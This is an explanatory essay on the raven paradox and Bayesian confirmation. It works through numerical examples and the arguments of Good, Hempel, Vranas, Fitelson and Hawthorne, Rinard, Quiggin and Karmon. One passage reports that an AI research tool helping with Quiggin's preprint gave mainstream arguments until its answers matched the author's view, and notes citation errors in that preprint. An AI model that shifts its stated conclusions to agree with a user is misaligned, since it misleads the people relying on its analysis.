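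This also explains what is wrong with indoor ornithology, since people already know that none of their furniture is a raven. In *The Ravens Paradox and/in Scientific Practice*, Weber, Beirlaen and De Bal likewise argue that Hempel's account justifies this practice only if the definition of evidence leaves out random sampling.

### Does the sampling procedure settle the paradox?

Downey concludes that there is no paradox for anyone who is clear about how the object was picked. His model makes the paradox look easier to resolve than it is, because everyone in it knows that there are exactly nine ravens. They learn nothing from finding that an object drawn from all things is not a raven, so Hempel's conclusion fails for such an object in Downey's world, although it holds in the two small worlds, where the number of ravens is unknown.

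Observing a black raven can also make H less probable. Fitelson and Hawthorne describe an example that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Either there are 100 ravens, all black, or there are 1,000 black ravens and a white one. In both cases there are a million other birds. Somebody draws a bird at random and it is a black raven. This is about ten times as probable in the second case, because there are ten times as many black ravens. If the two cases were equally likely at first, the probability of H falls from 50 to about 9 per cent.

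If she had drawn from the ravens, a black one would have raised the probability of H very slightly, since the probability of drawing it would have been 1 if H is true and 1000/1001 if it is false. Downey finds that it makes no difference whether a black raven is drawn from all things or from the ravens, but this result therefore depends on his fixed number of ravens. Either observation would matter little to a bettor, because even the one that cuts the probability of H to 9 per cent lowers her probability that the next raven is black only from 0.9995 to 0.9991.

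Rinard thinks Downey's kind of assumption is normally reasonable, because people do not usually change their estimate of the number of ravens when they learn what colour ravens are. If they do not, a non-black non-raven drawn from all things is neutral. But she gives an exception in which we know that all the ravens in the temperate zones are black, and that the only other birds that might be ravens are some white ones in the Arctic, which could be crows. H is then true only if the Arctic birds are crows. If they are, there are more non-black non-ravens, so drawing one from all things confirms H.

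Suppose her example has 50 black ravens, 50 white Arctic birds and 900 other things, half of them non-black, and the Arctic birds are equally likely to be all ravens or all crows. A random object is a non-black non-raven with probability 0.50 if they are crows and 0.45 if they are ravens. Learning that somebody drew one raises the probability of H from 0.50 to 0.526, and the probability that the next raven is black from 0.75 to 0.76. But if the observer can see that the object is a white shoe, neither probability changes, because there are just as many white shoes either way. The same is true if she draws the shoe from the non-black things. The result therefore depends on how much she learns about the object as well as how it was selected, and someone who looks at a shoe learns more than that it is a non-black non-raven.

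Downey's uniform prior also makes the colours of ravens independent of the colours of everything else. He says a different prior would change the strength of the evidence but not its direction. This is too strong, because if the colours are connected, a red apple drawn from all things can count for or against H. In *Ravens, Shoes and the Structure of Confirmation*, Quiggin (2025) argues that when the colours are independent, no shoe can confirm H, whatever one believes about the numbers of ravens and shoes. This is true of a shoe picked from the shoes, but the two small worlds are a counterexample for a shoe picked from everything.

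Downey also explains why ravens and apples behave differently in his model by saying that the question of how many ravens are black is not equivalent to the question of how many non-black things are non-ravens, so evidence that bears on one need not bear on the other. He is right about the two questions, but any evidence for "all ravens are black" is also evidence for "all non-black things are non-ravens", because equivalent claims have the same probability on any prior. Someone who starts by fixing the number of non-black things instead of the number of ravens has adopted a different prior.

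One part of Downey's account needs no assumption about numbers or colours, and Rinard explains why. If H is true, an object drawn from the ravens is certain to be black, and an object drawn from the non-black things is certain not to be a raven. Getting either result must raise the probability of H, as long as that result was not already certain.

The bettor has no such guarantee when the object comes from the non-black things. Suppose three worlds are equally likely.

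| World | Black ravens | White ravens | White shoes | Chance that a non-black thing is not a raven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ravens are black | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Most ravens are black | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| The only raven is white | 0 | 1 | 99 | 0.99 |

Somebody draws a non-black thing and it is a shoe. The probability of H rises from 0.33 to 0.40, but the probability that the next raven is black falls from 0.63 to 0.58. The shoe is strong evidence against the world where most ravens are black, in which the bettor would probably have won, and hardly any evidence against the world where she is sure to lose. A black raven drawn at random from all the ravens could not lower her chance of winning if the next draw is also from all the ravens. The probability of drawing a black raven in each world equals that world's share of black ravens, so seeing one can only raise the average share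 or leave it the same.

Real observers seldom sample at random. Another commenter on *Black ravens and red herrings* points out that people see ravens when they are outdoors looking at the sky, and that white ravens might live only on one island. *Resolving the Raven Paradox*, a manuscript, raises a harder problem for the naturalist. H covers ravens that died long ago and ravens that have not hatched yet, and nobody can sample those. If she treats living ravens as a fair sample of all ravens, she has to assume that nothing in the past or future makes some of them another colour. The bettor needs only a much weaker assumption if her bet is about a raven she expects to meet this week.

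## State what connects ravens with other things

We need a view about how ravens and shoes are related before we can say what a shoe shows about ravens, even if we know exactly how an observer picked the shoe. Quiggin illustrates this with a world that contains one raven and one shoe, each of which may be black or non-black. If their colours are independent, looking at the shoe gives no information about the raven, even though H is still equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens".

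If the colours of ravens and shoes are connected, a white shoe can count against H. Imagine a group of islands, some shady and some so sunny that feathers and leather both bleach. On a shady island, every raven is black and 20 per cent of the shoes are white. On a sunny island, half the ravens and 80 per cent of the shoes are white. A visitor who thinks her island is equally likely to be shady or sunny picks a shoe at random, and it is white. A white shoe is four times as probable on a sunny island, so the probability of H falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the probability that the next raven is black falls from 0.75 to 0.60.

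### Two cards from one deck

Quiggin also gives a case in which a non-raven supports H. Somebody deals two cards from a deck of 26 red and 26 black cards. One card stands for a raven and the other for a non-raven. Before anyone looks, the raven card is black with probability 1/2. If the other card is red, 26 of the remaining 51 cards are black, so the probability rises to 26/51, or about 0.51.

With only one raven, H and the next-raven prediction are the same claim. If the dealer deals more raven cards, they are different claims. A red non-raven card multiplies the probability that k raven cards are all black by 52/(52 − k), for any k up to 26. With ten raven cards, this probability rises by 24 per cent, from about 1 in 2,978 to 1 in 2,406. But the probability that any particular raven card is black still rises only to 26/51, so the fair price of the bettor's $10 ticket rises from $5.00 to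 $5.10. The naturalist gains proportionally more because H requires all ten cards to be black, and removing a red card makes each of them slightly more likely to be black.

The red card is evidence because the deck has a fixed number of red cards, and one has gone to a non-raven. Ravens and shoes do not get their colours from a shared stock. Anyone who thinks that real shoes support H for a similar reason should be able to say what connects the colours of shoes and ravens, as the deck connects the colours in the card example.

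### Quiggin's condition on the prior

Write PR for the share of ravens that are black and PN for the share of non-ravens that are black. Quiggin holds that a non-black non-raven confirms H only if

E[PN | PR = 1] < E[PN | PR < 1],

where E stands for the expected value. In words, the observer must expect fewer of the non-ravens to be black if all ravens are black than if some are not. The cards meet this condition, because the non-raven card is black with probability 25/51 if the raven card is black and 26/51 if it is red. The sunny and shady islands reverse it.

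This is the right condition for the naturalist if somebody draws the object from the non-ravens. The bettor needs a different one, because she cares about every possible share of black ravens and not only about whether it is 100 per cent. A non-black non-raven helps her if black ravens tend to be more common where black non-ravens are less common. Suppose three islands are equally likely:

| Black ravens | Non-black non-ravens |
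|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 0% | 70% |

Somebody draws a non-raven and finds that it is not black. Quiggin's condition holds, and the probability of H rises from 0.33 to 0.38. But the probability that the next raven is black falls from 0.63 to 0.45, because the island with no black ravens has become much more likely.

The two small worlds are a counterexample to Quiggin's claim that no shoe can confirm H when the colours are independent. He reasons that independence rules out confirmation for any fixed numbers of ravens and shoes, so it must also do so for any mixture of such populations. But the probability of H is an average over the possible populations, weighted by their probabilities. Drawing a shoe from all objects makes populations with few ravens more probable, so the average changes even if the shoe's colour makes no difference within any of them. Such a draw can also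 confirm H when the prior doesn't meet his condition, since the expected share of black shoes in the small worlds was the same whether or not H was true.

The preprint also contains historical mistakes. It says Hempel dismissed Good's example in a 1945 paper, but Good published the example in 1967. It describes the example as an urn model about non-black non-ravens, when it is about a black crow. It also credits Fitelson and Hawthorne with defending priors that link the colours of ravens and non-ravens, which they do not do.

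Quiggin, writing as John Q (2026), explained in *Ravens and robots* that he had produced the paper with OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool. He supplied the argument about the raven and the shoe. The tool provided references and gave arguments for the mainstream view until its answers agreed with his. He had no plans to submit the paper to a journal and warned that people need to check citations in work written this way.

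### What takes the place of the white ravens

Two commenters on John Q's post disagreed about whether drawing a seagull from an urn is evidence about the ravens in it. The urn holds either two black ravens and 98 blue seagulls, or one black raven, one white raven and 98 blue seagulls. One commenter thought the seagull slightly favoured there being no white raven, since the probability of drawing something other than a white raven is 1 if there is none and 0.99 if there is one. The other replied that the probability of drawing a seagull is 0.98 either way, so the draw favours neither possibility.

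Each of them is right about a different piece of information. Rinard points out that learning only that an object is not a non-black raven confirms H if this wasn't already certain, because H guarantees it. Also learning that the object is a seagull can cancel that support.

The first commenter then suggested that the result was peculiar to this urn, in which a black raven replaces the white one if H is true. If a seagull replaces it instead, the urn holds either one black raven and 99 seagulls (if H is true) or one black raven, one white raven and 98 seagulls (if H is false). Drawing a seagull now favours H, with a likelihood ratio of 99/98.

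The same question arises for any population. Suppose that if H is false, a world of 1,000 objects contains 90 black ravens, 10 white ravens, 300 black non-ravens and 600 non-black non-ravens. If H is true, there are no white ravens, so other objects must bring the total to 1,000. The table gives the likelihood ratio for H when somebody draws one object from the 1,000.

| What changes if H is true | Black raven | Black non-raven | Non-black non-raven |
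|---|---|---|---|
| 10 more black ravens | 1.11 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 more non-black non-ravens | 1 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 10 more black non-ravens | 1 | 1.03 | 1 |
| 10 more black ravens, 10 more non-black non-ravens, 10 fewer black non-ravens | 1.11 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

The standard Bayesian solution requires the bottom row, even though it looks contrived. Its defenders usually assume that H doesn't change the probability that a random object is a raven or the probability that it is non-black. To keep the number of ravens at 100, the ten white ravens must become black, and to keep the number of non-black things at 610, there must be ten more non-black non-ravens. Rinard shows that both can happen only if the number of black non-ravens falls, so a black shoe has to count against H. She finds this as absurd as the conclusion that Bayesians set out to explain.

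The top row is her own solution. She keeps the assumption about ravens but gives up the one about non-black things, because someone who learns that all ravens are black should expect slightly more black things and slightly fewer non-black ones. A black raven then confirms H, and shoes of either colour are neutral. She attributes the difference to ravens being a more natural kind than black things.

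That seems a sensible default for real ravens, because learning their colour gives nobody a reason to revise an estimate of how many shoes exist. But someone with evidence of a connection between ravens and shoes should use a different row.

The choice makes little difference to the bettor. If H has a probability of 0.5, her probability that the next raven is black starts at 0.95 in every row. A black raven raises it to about 0.953 at most, and a white shoe to about 0.9504.

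### Vranas's objection

Vranas raised the problem with non-black things before Rinard did. He imagines trying to convince his grandmother that every philosopher is brilliant. He picks a name at random from the telephone directory, finds that the man is neither brilliant nor a philosopher, and offers this as confirmation. His grandmother asks why learning that a random person is not brilliant should have no effect on the hypothesis. She has a point, because it might suggest that brilliance is rare, among philosophers as well as everyone else.

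His argument uses a formula for the effect of drawing a non-black non-raven (E) from all objects:

P(H | E) = P(H) × [P(non-black | H) / P(non-black)] ÷ P(non-raven | non-black).

Almost every non-black thing is a non-raven, so dividing by the last term raises the result very slightly. If the fraction in square brackets is exactly 1, as the standard solution assumes, the shoe has no other effect.

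But the result is very sensitive to that fraction. Suppose H has a probability of 0.5 and one non-black thing in a million is a raven. If the fraction is 1, the shoe raises the probability of H by half a millionth. If it is 0.99, because the observer would expect 1 per cent fewer non-black things if H were true, the shoe lowers the probability of H to about 0.495. If it is 1.01, the shoe raises it to about 0.505. Either change is about 10,000 times as large as the effect the standard solution describes. So the support can be positive but tiny only if the fraction is extremely close to 1.

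Vranas found that hardly anyone had defended this assumption. The philosopher James Woodward argued that learning that all masses obey the inverse square law would give us no reason to change our estimate of how many masses there are. Vranas replies that someone whose prior connects the law to the number of masses will deny this. One could also argue that H seems irrelevant to whether a random object is black, so the object should be equally likely to be black whether H is true or false. But Vranas shows that this kind of reasoning leads to contradictions when people divide the same possibilities in different ways. Applied consistently, it would make the chance of drawing a raven independent of how many ravens there are.

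Vranas also finds the arguments against the assumption unconvincing. Richard Swinburne argued that learning H should make us expect more black things, partly because other things may resemble ravens. Vranas asks why we should suppose that they do. Maher argued in 1999 that H should make black objects more probable, because it rules out non-black ravens but doesn't rule out any black objects. Vranas answers that this works only if none of the probability taken from non-black ravens goes to non-black non-ravens, and anyone who thinks a white shoe confirms H will say that some of it does.

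Vranas concludes that a reasonable person may accept the assumption or reject it. Reasonable people can then disagree about whether a white shoe confirms H. This is a more serious problem for the standard solution than a refutation of its arithmetic, because its defenders wanted to say what anyone should conclude from a white shoe.

Vranas offers them a fallback, which is that people may assume without thinking that H has no bearing on how many things are non-black, and then mistake minute support for none. People make similar assumptions elsewhere. If told that a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, many would probably say that there is an even chance of an edge of at most 1 cm. But the cubes have volumes of up to 8 cubic centimetres, and similar reasoning gives a one-in-eight chance of a volume of at most 1 cubic centimetre, though both conditions describe the same cubes. Vranas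 acknowledges that only evidence about how people reason could show whether the fallback explains their reaction to the shoe.

### Fitelson and Hawthorne's weaker assumptions

Fitelson and Hawthorne avoid the dispute by aiming for less. They ask when a black raven leaves H more probable than a non-black non-raven does, whether or not either of them confirms H. The answer depends on three numbers:

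- q is how many times as likely a random object is to be non-black as to be a raven, if H is false.
- r is the same ratio if H is true.
- p is the probability that a raven is black if H is false.

They prove that the likelihood ratio for a black raven, divided by the likelihood ratio for a non-black non-raven, equals

[q − (1 − p)] / (p × r).

The black raven is better evidence for H if this is above 1. In the world of 1,000 objects, q is 610/100, or 6.1, and p is 0.9. If ten black ravens replace the white ravens, r is 6 and the result is 1.11, so the black raven is better evidence. If ten non-black non-ravens replace the white ravens instead, r is about 6.78 and the result is 0.98, so a white shoe is slightly better evidence.

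Fitelson and Hawthorne think that in the real world q and r are nearly equal and both at least a billion. The result is then very close to 1/p. If 95 per cent of ravens would still be black with H false, a black raven has a likelihood ratio about 1.05 times that of a white shoe. This advantage is small for one observation but grows over many.

None of this requires H to be independent of how many ravens or non-black things there are. There could be ten times as many of both if H were true as if it were false, and q and r would still be equal. Fitelson and Hawthorne also give a version in terms of evidence, in which it is enough that non-black things would outnumber ravens if H were true, and that learning only that an object is a raven is not much worse for H than learning only that it is non-black.

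They also clarify that Vranas proved that the tiny support Bayesians want requires the probability of a non-black object to be nearly the same whether or not H is true. This is much weaker than strict independence. Someone who judges that one white shoe can't matter much either way could therefore infer the near-equality from that judgement.

Rinard accepts their result but thinks it leaves too much open. It allows both a black raven and a white shoe to count strongly against H, as long as the raven counts against it less. It also concerns only H, so a bettor can't use it to tell which observation should raise the price of her ticket more.

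### Good's crows

Good (1967), in *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring*, used crows instead of ravens. In his example there are either 100 black crows, or 1,000 black crows and a white one, and in both cases there are a million other birds. The number of crows therefore depends heavily on whether H is true, which breaks the condition that Fitelson and Hawthorne rely on.

He splits the random draw of a black crow into two pieces of evidence, that the bird is a crow and that the crow is black. If all crows are black, the chance of drawing a crow is 100 in 1,000,100. If one is white, it is 1,001 in 1,001,001. The likelihood ratio for "crow" is about 0.1, which is strong evidence against H. Given that the bird is a crow, the likelihood ratio for "black" is only 1.001. Multiplying the two gives almost exactly 0.1, which is why the probability of H fell from 50 to about 9 per cent.

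The crow's blackness supports H, but much too weakly to outweigh the evidence against H from finding a crow at all. Good used this to explain why people expect a black crow to support H. They are thinking of a bird they already know is a crow, and learning that it is black can only support H. But if they already know that a bird is black, learning that it is a crow may count against H.

Suppose half of the million other birds are non-black. Then r is 5,000 and q is about 500, and Fitelson and Hawthorne's formula gives 0.1. A black crow is therefore far worse for H than a white gull, which very slightly supports H.

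This lowers the fair price of a $10 ticket on the next crow being black by less than half a cent, because even in the world that has become more probable, only one crow in 1,001 is white.

### Hempel's reply and Good's answer

Hempel (1967), in *The White Shoe: No Red Herring*, replied that Good had changed the evidence. The Nicod condition is about the sentence "c is a crow and c is black", considered by itself. Good's evidence also includes the make-up of both worlds and the random draw. Hempel agreed that adding information can turn support into its opposite. If we add that another bird, d, is a non-black crow, the enlarged evidence refutes H, but nobody would conclude that the first sentence alone fails to support H.

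He had another reason for treating sentences rather than birds as evidence. A black crow with an albino sister supports H if it is described only as a black crow, but refutes H if the description includes its albino sister.

Hempel was right that Good's example contains much more information than the sentence about c. But his reply is hard to reconcile with his own theory. Fitelson (2006) argues in *The Paradox of Confirmation* that Good could have pointed out that the theory does not let background knowledge cancel support in the way Hempel needed. Hempel's 1945 warning was also about already knowing that the object is not a raven, and it does not obviously exclude statistics about how many crows there might be, which are a different kind of knowledge.

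Instead, Good tried to meet the challenge in *The White Shoe Qua Herring Is Pink* (1968), which Fitelson and Hawthorne quote. He imagined an infinitely intelligent newborn baby who understands logic, English and probability but has seen nothing. The baby defines a crow in detail and decides that crows are very unlikely to exist. If there are no crows, H is true because it has no exceptions, so the baby starts out nearly certain of H. But if crows do exist, they may well come in several colours. Discovering even a black crow would therefore make the baby less confident that all crows are black.

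Fitelson and Hawthorne call this counterexample "rather lame". They object that Good had no theory of what probabilities someone with no information should have, so he could not show that the baby's probabilities were right. They think Maher finally answered Hempel in 2004, by using Carnap-style probabilities to build a case in which, without any background evidence, a black raven lowers the probability of H.

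Most Bayesians would still not think this settles the matter, because they doubt that there are any correct probabilities for someone who knows nothing. In a comment on *Ravens and robots*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran wrote that Hempel had wanted a formal logic of confirmation, but that confirmation always depends on substantive information in the prior, except when the claims are logically related, as when a white raven refutes H.

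In Maher's case, the same black raven has opposite effects on the naturalist and the bettor. A universe contains exactly two objects. Before anyone looks, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a raven and a 1 in 10 chance of being black. There are probably no ravens, so the probability of H is 0.9985. The rule gives even odds that being a raven and being black are unrelated.

One of the objects then turns out to be a black raven. Under Maher's rule, the chance that the other object is also a raven rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3. If it is a raven, its chance of being black is 0.4 when the two properties are unrelated and almost 1 when they are related, which averages 0.70. The chance that the other object is a non-black raven is therefore about 1/3 × 0.30, or 0.10, and the probability of H falls to 0.8995.

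So the naturalist should be less confident that all ravens are black. The bettor's probability that the other object is black if it is a raven has risen from 0.10 to 0.70. If her ticket pays $10 and she gets her money back when the object is not a raven, the ticket's fair price rises from $1 to about $7.

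## Add up many weak observations

Good and Maher each asked what a single black raven shows. But people see many ravens over a lifetime, and far more shoes, leaves and cars, so the naturalist and the bettor both have to add up their evidence. According to the standard Bayesian solution, each white shoe supports H by too little to notice. Karmon (2026) argues in *Have Bayesians Solved the Paradox of the Ravens?* that, on the solution's own assumptions, these small amounts add up, so that all the non-black non-ravens a person sees support H by an amount comparable to the support from all the black ravens.

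### The standard calculation

The standard solution makes three assumptions about an object that somebody picks at random from everything there is:

1. The object is far more likely to be non-black than to be a raven.
2. H makes no difference to the probability that it is a raven.
3. H makes no difference to the probability that it is non-black.

Vranas found hardly any defence of the third assumption, but all three are assumed in this example. An imaginary world contains 10 million objects, including 100 ravens and 6 million non-black things. If H is false, 10 of the ravens are white. If H is true, those 10 ravens are black, so 10 other things must be non-black instead of black to keep the non-black total at 6 million.

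| Object | Number if H is false | Number if H is true | Likelihood ratio | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black raven | 90 | 100 | 1.11 | 0.105 |
| White raven | 10 | 0 | 0 | refutes H |
| Non-black non-raven | 5,999,990 | 6,000,000 | 1.00000167 | 0.00000167 |
| Black non-raven | 3,999,910 | 3,999,900 | 0.9999975 | −0.0000025 |

The likelihood ratio for many draws is the product of the ratios for each draw, but it is easier to add their logarithms (natural logarithms throughout). A positive log-likelihood ratio supports H, a negative one is evidence against it, and zero is neither. Adding them is correct if the draws are independent both when H is true and when it is false.

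For the general formulas, let b, w and n be the probabilities of drawing a black raven, a white raven and a non-black non-raven if H is false. If H is true, the second and third assumptions raise the probability of a black raven to b + w and that of a non-black non-raven to n + w. The log-likelihood ratios are therefore

black raven: log(1 + w/b)

non-black non-raven: log(1 + w/n).

Both probabilities rise by the same amount, w, but n is so much larger than b that the rise is negligible relative to n. In the made-up world, one black raven supports H about 63,000 times as strongly as one white shoe.

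### Karmon's objection

A white shoe is weak evidence because there are so many non-black things, but for the same reason people see a lot of them. If H is true in the made-up world, there are 60,000 non-black non-ravens for each black raven. Someone who draws at random can expect to see about 60,000 of them per black raven, and

60,000 × 0.00000167 ≈ 0.100.

That is 95 per cent of the support from the black raven. Adding more shoes to the world would not help, because each one would support H less but she would see proportionally more of them.

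Karmon puts this in terms of x, the ratio of black to non-black ravens that one expects if H is false (b/w). One black raven gives H support of log(1 + 1/x). The number of non-black non-ravens per black raven is (n + w)/(b + w), and each gives support of about w/n. Since w is tiny compared with n, the product is about w/(b + w), so the non-black non-ravens that go with one black raven give

1/(1 + x).

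This is simply the share of ravens that would be non-black if H were false. The number of shoes has dropped out.

| x | Black ravens if H is false | One black raven | Non-black non-ravens per black raven | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 10% | 2.303 | 0.900 | 39% |
| 1/3 | 25% | 1.386 | 0.750 | 54% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 | 72% |
| 9 | 90% | 0.105 | 0.100 | 95% |
| 19 | 95% | 0.051 | 0.050 | 97% |

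Karmon uses the first three values of x as examples. Fitelson and Hawthorne consider values like the last two realistic, since most ravens would surely be black even if H were false. The objection is therefore strongest for actual ravens.

Fitelson and Hawthorne add up observations, but they compare equal numbers of each kind. If 90 per cent of ravens would be black with H false, the combined likelihood ratio of 100 black ravens is about 37,600 times that of 100 non-black non-ravens. But nobody sees equal numbers. On the standard assumptions, the non-black non-ravens a person would see along with 100 black ravens have a combined likelihood ratio of about 22,000, so the black ravens' ratio is less than twice as large.

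Karmon counts the shoes one would expect per black raven if H is true, and this choice favours the standard solution. Someone unsure about H should expect more shoes per black raven, because there may be fewer black ravens. The support from these shoes is then 1/(P(H) + x). If x is 1 and P(H) is 1/3, this is 0.75, more than the 0.69 from the black raven.

In the row for x = 1/3, we cannot just multiply the first raven's support by the number of ravens. Karmon reaches this value of x by supposing that if H is false, it is equally likely that half the ravens are black or that none are. The first black raven rules out the possibility that none are, and x then rises to 1. Ten black ravens therefore give total support of 7.6 rather than 13.9, and the non-black non-ravens that go with them give 5.7. This correction helps Karmon, because it raises the non-ravens' support from 54 to 75 per cent of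 the ravens' support.

Siebel (2004) had already raised the problem in *Der Rabe und der Bayesianist*, though Karmon finds it surprising that nobody had noticed it. Siebel objected that, on the Bayesian account, a great many non-black non-ravens would substantially confirm H. The English abstract, *The Raven and the Bayesian*, calls this consequence "bizarre". Karmon's contribution is to show how large the total is and how little it depends on the details.

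### The grandmother who never saw a raven

Karmon uses his late grandmother to illustrate the problem. Suppose she started with the same beliefs as he did and saw similar things, except that she never saw a raven or heard what colour they are. Suppose also that the non-black non-ravens he has seen support H as much as the black ravens he has seen. She lived more than twice as long as he has, so she saw more than twice as many non-black non-ravens. She would then have had better evidence than he has that all ravens are black.

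If the non-ravens give only half as much support as the ravens, she would have to be more than three times his age, which Karmon notes she once was. With the figures in the table, she needs to be about 2.05 times his age if x is 9, 2.4 times if x is 1, and 3.6 times if x is 1/9.

To avoid this, defenders of the standard solution need the non-ravens' total to be negligible. That total can never be more than 1, so it is negligible only if a single black raven gives enormous support, which means that black ravens would be almost impossible if H were false. For the total to be under 5 per cent of the ravens' support, x has to be below about 1 in 90 million, which Karmon compares to the chance of winning a lottery. For it to be under 1 per cent, x has to be below about 10⁻⁴³, which is comparable to the chance of winning the lottery six times in a row.

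People would have to be practically certain that if not all ravens are black, none are. They would also need similar beliefs about every other generalisation of this kind, for instance that if not all parrots are green, none are, but nobody believes such things.

### The same problem for the bettor

Karmon writes only about H, but his argument applies to the bettor as well. Suppose H has one rival, on which a fixed share of ravens is black. That share is x/(1 + x), so the probability that the next raven is black is

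P(H) + (1 − P(H)) × x/(1 + x) = x/(1 + x) + P(H)/(1 + x).

Only P(H) changes as evidence comes in, which gives a simple rule:

rise in the next-raven probability = rise in P(H) / (1 + x).

If x is 1, for example, the non-black non-ravens that go with one black raven raise P(H) from 0.50 to 0.62. The probability that the next raven is black rises by half as much, from 0.75 to 0.81. The table gives the fair price of a ticket that pays $10 if the next raven is black, for someone who starts with P(H) at 0.5.

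| x | Before | After one black raven | After only the non-black non-ravens that go with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | $5.50 | $9.18 | $7.40 |
| 1/3 | $6.25 | $8.50 | $7.59 |
| 1 | $7.50 | $8.33 | $8.11 |
| 9 | $9.50 | $9.53 | $9.52 |

If the grandmother has seen as many non-black non-ravens as usually go with ten black ravens, and x is 1, her probability for H is 0.993. She should then pay up to $9.97 for a ticket that was worth $7.50 to her before she had seen anything. Most people would find this at least as strange as her confidence in H.

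This is a problem for anyone who hopes to escape the paradox just by asking about the next raven. In the two small worlds, the white shoe made H more probable without changing the next-raven probability, because it was evidence that there were few ravens. The standard assumptions rule this out by keeping the number of ravens fixed. Finding a non-black non-raven then suggests that fewer non-black things are ravens, and so that more ravens are black. By Peden's definition, the white shoe predictively confirms "all ravens are black". His distinction separates the naturalist from the bettor only if they reject the standard assumptions or have more complicated beliefs about what happens if H is false.

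### The black things she also saw

The grandmother must also have seen coal, hats and black cats, which count slightly against H on the standard assumptions. Vranas defended Bayesians on this point by saying that each one counts against H only minutely, but this is no better than the same defence of white shoes. In the made-up world there are about 40,000 black non-ravens per black raven if H is true, and

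40,000 × −0.0000025 = −0.100.

This cancels the 0.100 from the non-black non-ravens. The same happens for any x, as long as both kinds of non-raven vastly outnumber ravens, because the total for the black non-ravens is about −1/(1 + x). Karmon mentions in a footnote that this total is not negligible, but he does not add it to the total for the non-black non-ravens. Adding the two shows that his grandmother's lifetime of looking at non-ravens would teach her almost nothing about ravens, and her ticket would still be worth about $7.50.

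Karmon could reply that the cancellation depends on her seeing black and non-black non-ravens in the expected proportions. Suppose she lived somewhere with fewer black things, and 70 per cent of the non-ravens she saw were non-black instead of the expected 60. For every 100,000 things she saw, H would gain support of about 0.04, or 40 per cent of what a black raven gives. Over a long life, that could again add up to as much support as several black ravens give.

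But this assumes that she knew beforehand exactly how many non-black things the world contains. Suppose instead that she thinks the number could be any whole number from 5 million to 7 million, each equally likely whether or not H is true. All three standard assumptions still hold, and one randomly drawn white shoe supports H by the same tiny amount as before.

Suppose she now counts every non-raven in the world and finds 6 million non-black ones. The total number of non-black things is then 6 million if H is true and 6,000,010 if H is false, because ten ravens are also non-black. She thought these two totals equally likely, so the complete count doesn't change her probability for H. Only a count within ten of either end of her range could change it, and the chance of that is about 1 in 200,000. A more realistic spread of probabilities would not have such sharp ends, but the count would still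 change her probability very little, because nobody can predict the number of non-black things to within ten.

Karmon's calculation treats every draw as independent, with fixed probabilities. He shows that putting the objects back after each draw makes little difference, but not knowing the proportions matters more. Someone who sees more white things than she expected should conclude that white things are more common than she thought, or more common where she lives.

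So the grandmother's evidence about ravens is no better than her grandson's. But Karmon is right that the white things by themselves give H far more support than "too little to notice" suggests. The standard solution avoids an absurd total only because black hats count against H and offset the support from white shoes.

### Giving up an independence assumption

On Rinard's solution, which drops the third assumption, non-ravens of either colour are neutral. Neither the naturalist nor the bettor learns anything from them, however many they observe.

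Karmon agrees that the support has to be zero, but doubts that prior probabilities can explain why. Without relying on the three standard assumptions, he considers any account on which non-black non-ravens support H but their total support is negligible compared with that of the black ravens. In one of his examples, a black raven is ten times as probable if H is true as if it is false, and "negligible" means less than a hundredth of the black ravens' support. If there are 1,000 non-black non-ravens per black raven when H is true, there must be between 9,999.77 and 10,000 when H is false. With a billion in place of 1,000, the range is still only 0.23 wide. Karmon calls this requirement too exact to take seriously.

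Karmon's condition looks less exact when we count objects instead of comparing ratios. Suppose there are 100 black ravens if H is true, and 10 black and 90 white ones if it is false. The condition then requires more non-black non-ravens if H is true, but at most 2.3 more. Anyone who thinks that the colour of ravens has almost nothing to do with the number of shoes will easily stay below that limit. The standard assumptions exceed it because they require 90 more non-black non-ravens if H is true, to replace the 90 white ravens.

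Observing a non-black non-raven gives H exactly zero support only if the expected share of non-black non-ravens is the same whether or not H is true. Karmon sees no reason why people's priors should meet this condition for every generalisation that gives rise to the paradox. He says that Rinard's reason, which depends on ravens being a more natural kind than black things, is metaphysical and not particularly Bayesian.

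That fairly describes where her premise comes from, but every Bayesian calculation needs premises. As Sprenger (2020) points out in *The Paradoxes of Confirmation*, the rules of Bayesian inference do not determine which prior beliefs are reasonable. He thinks Fitelson and Hawthorne have arguably explained why a black raven is better evidence than a white shoe, but that arguments that the shoe provides almost no support rest on disputable assumptions. Rinard's assumption is also disputable, as her own example of the Arctic birds shows, but it remains a sensible default.

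### Giving up random sampling

In *Resolving the Raven Paradox*, Barry Ward criticises the whole approach of drawing objects at random. A sensible researcher who has seen plenty of black ravens in Britain goes to the Arctic, where many animals are white, instead of looking at more British ravens. Ward thinks she is testing a causal claim, that being a raven, or something that necessarily goes with it, causes blackness. If she finds black ravens in every sort of environment that might affect their colour, she can be confident of the causal claim, and H follows from it. If there are no ravens in the Arctic, she can take some there and see what happens.

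On this account she doesn't need to look at shoes, and Ward says she should ignore any she happens to see, because working out what each one shows would waste her time.

This is a good description of how somebody would investigate ravens, but saving time is a weak answer to Karmon. Ward concedes that a rock somebody trips over could be marginal evidence for H. If all such objects together provided as much evidence as many ravens, it would make sense to spend an afternoon estimating the total. He also acknowledges that a person who registers evidence without updating on it is open to a Dutch book argument, which describes a series of bets that each look fair to her but together guarantee a loss. So the bettor cannot leave out the shoes merely because they are tedious to count. She needs a reason to think they are irrelevant, and Ward's advice, unlike Rinard's assumption, does not give her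 one.

### Does the total have to be negligible?

Karmon's argument also depends on his demand that all the non-black non-ravens people see should together give negligible support to H, which cannot hold for every way of looking. Someone who has examined every non-black thing in the world and found no ravens knows that H is true, even if she has never seen a raven. Her method is like that of the bartender who asks everyone with an alcoholic drink for proof of age.

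Karmon can reply that he means people who come across things in the ordinary way, without sorting them by colour first. The demand is more reasonable for them, but it still matters what they know about the things they saw. Suppose the grandmother drew a million objects at random from the made-up world and remembers only that none was a white raven. If H is false, each draw had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a white raven, so she had only a 37 per cent chance of drawing none. This evidence favours H by a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, nearly as much as ten black ravens. If she started with P(H) at 0.5, it raises the value of her ticket from $9.50 to $9.73.

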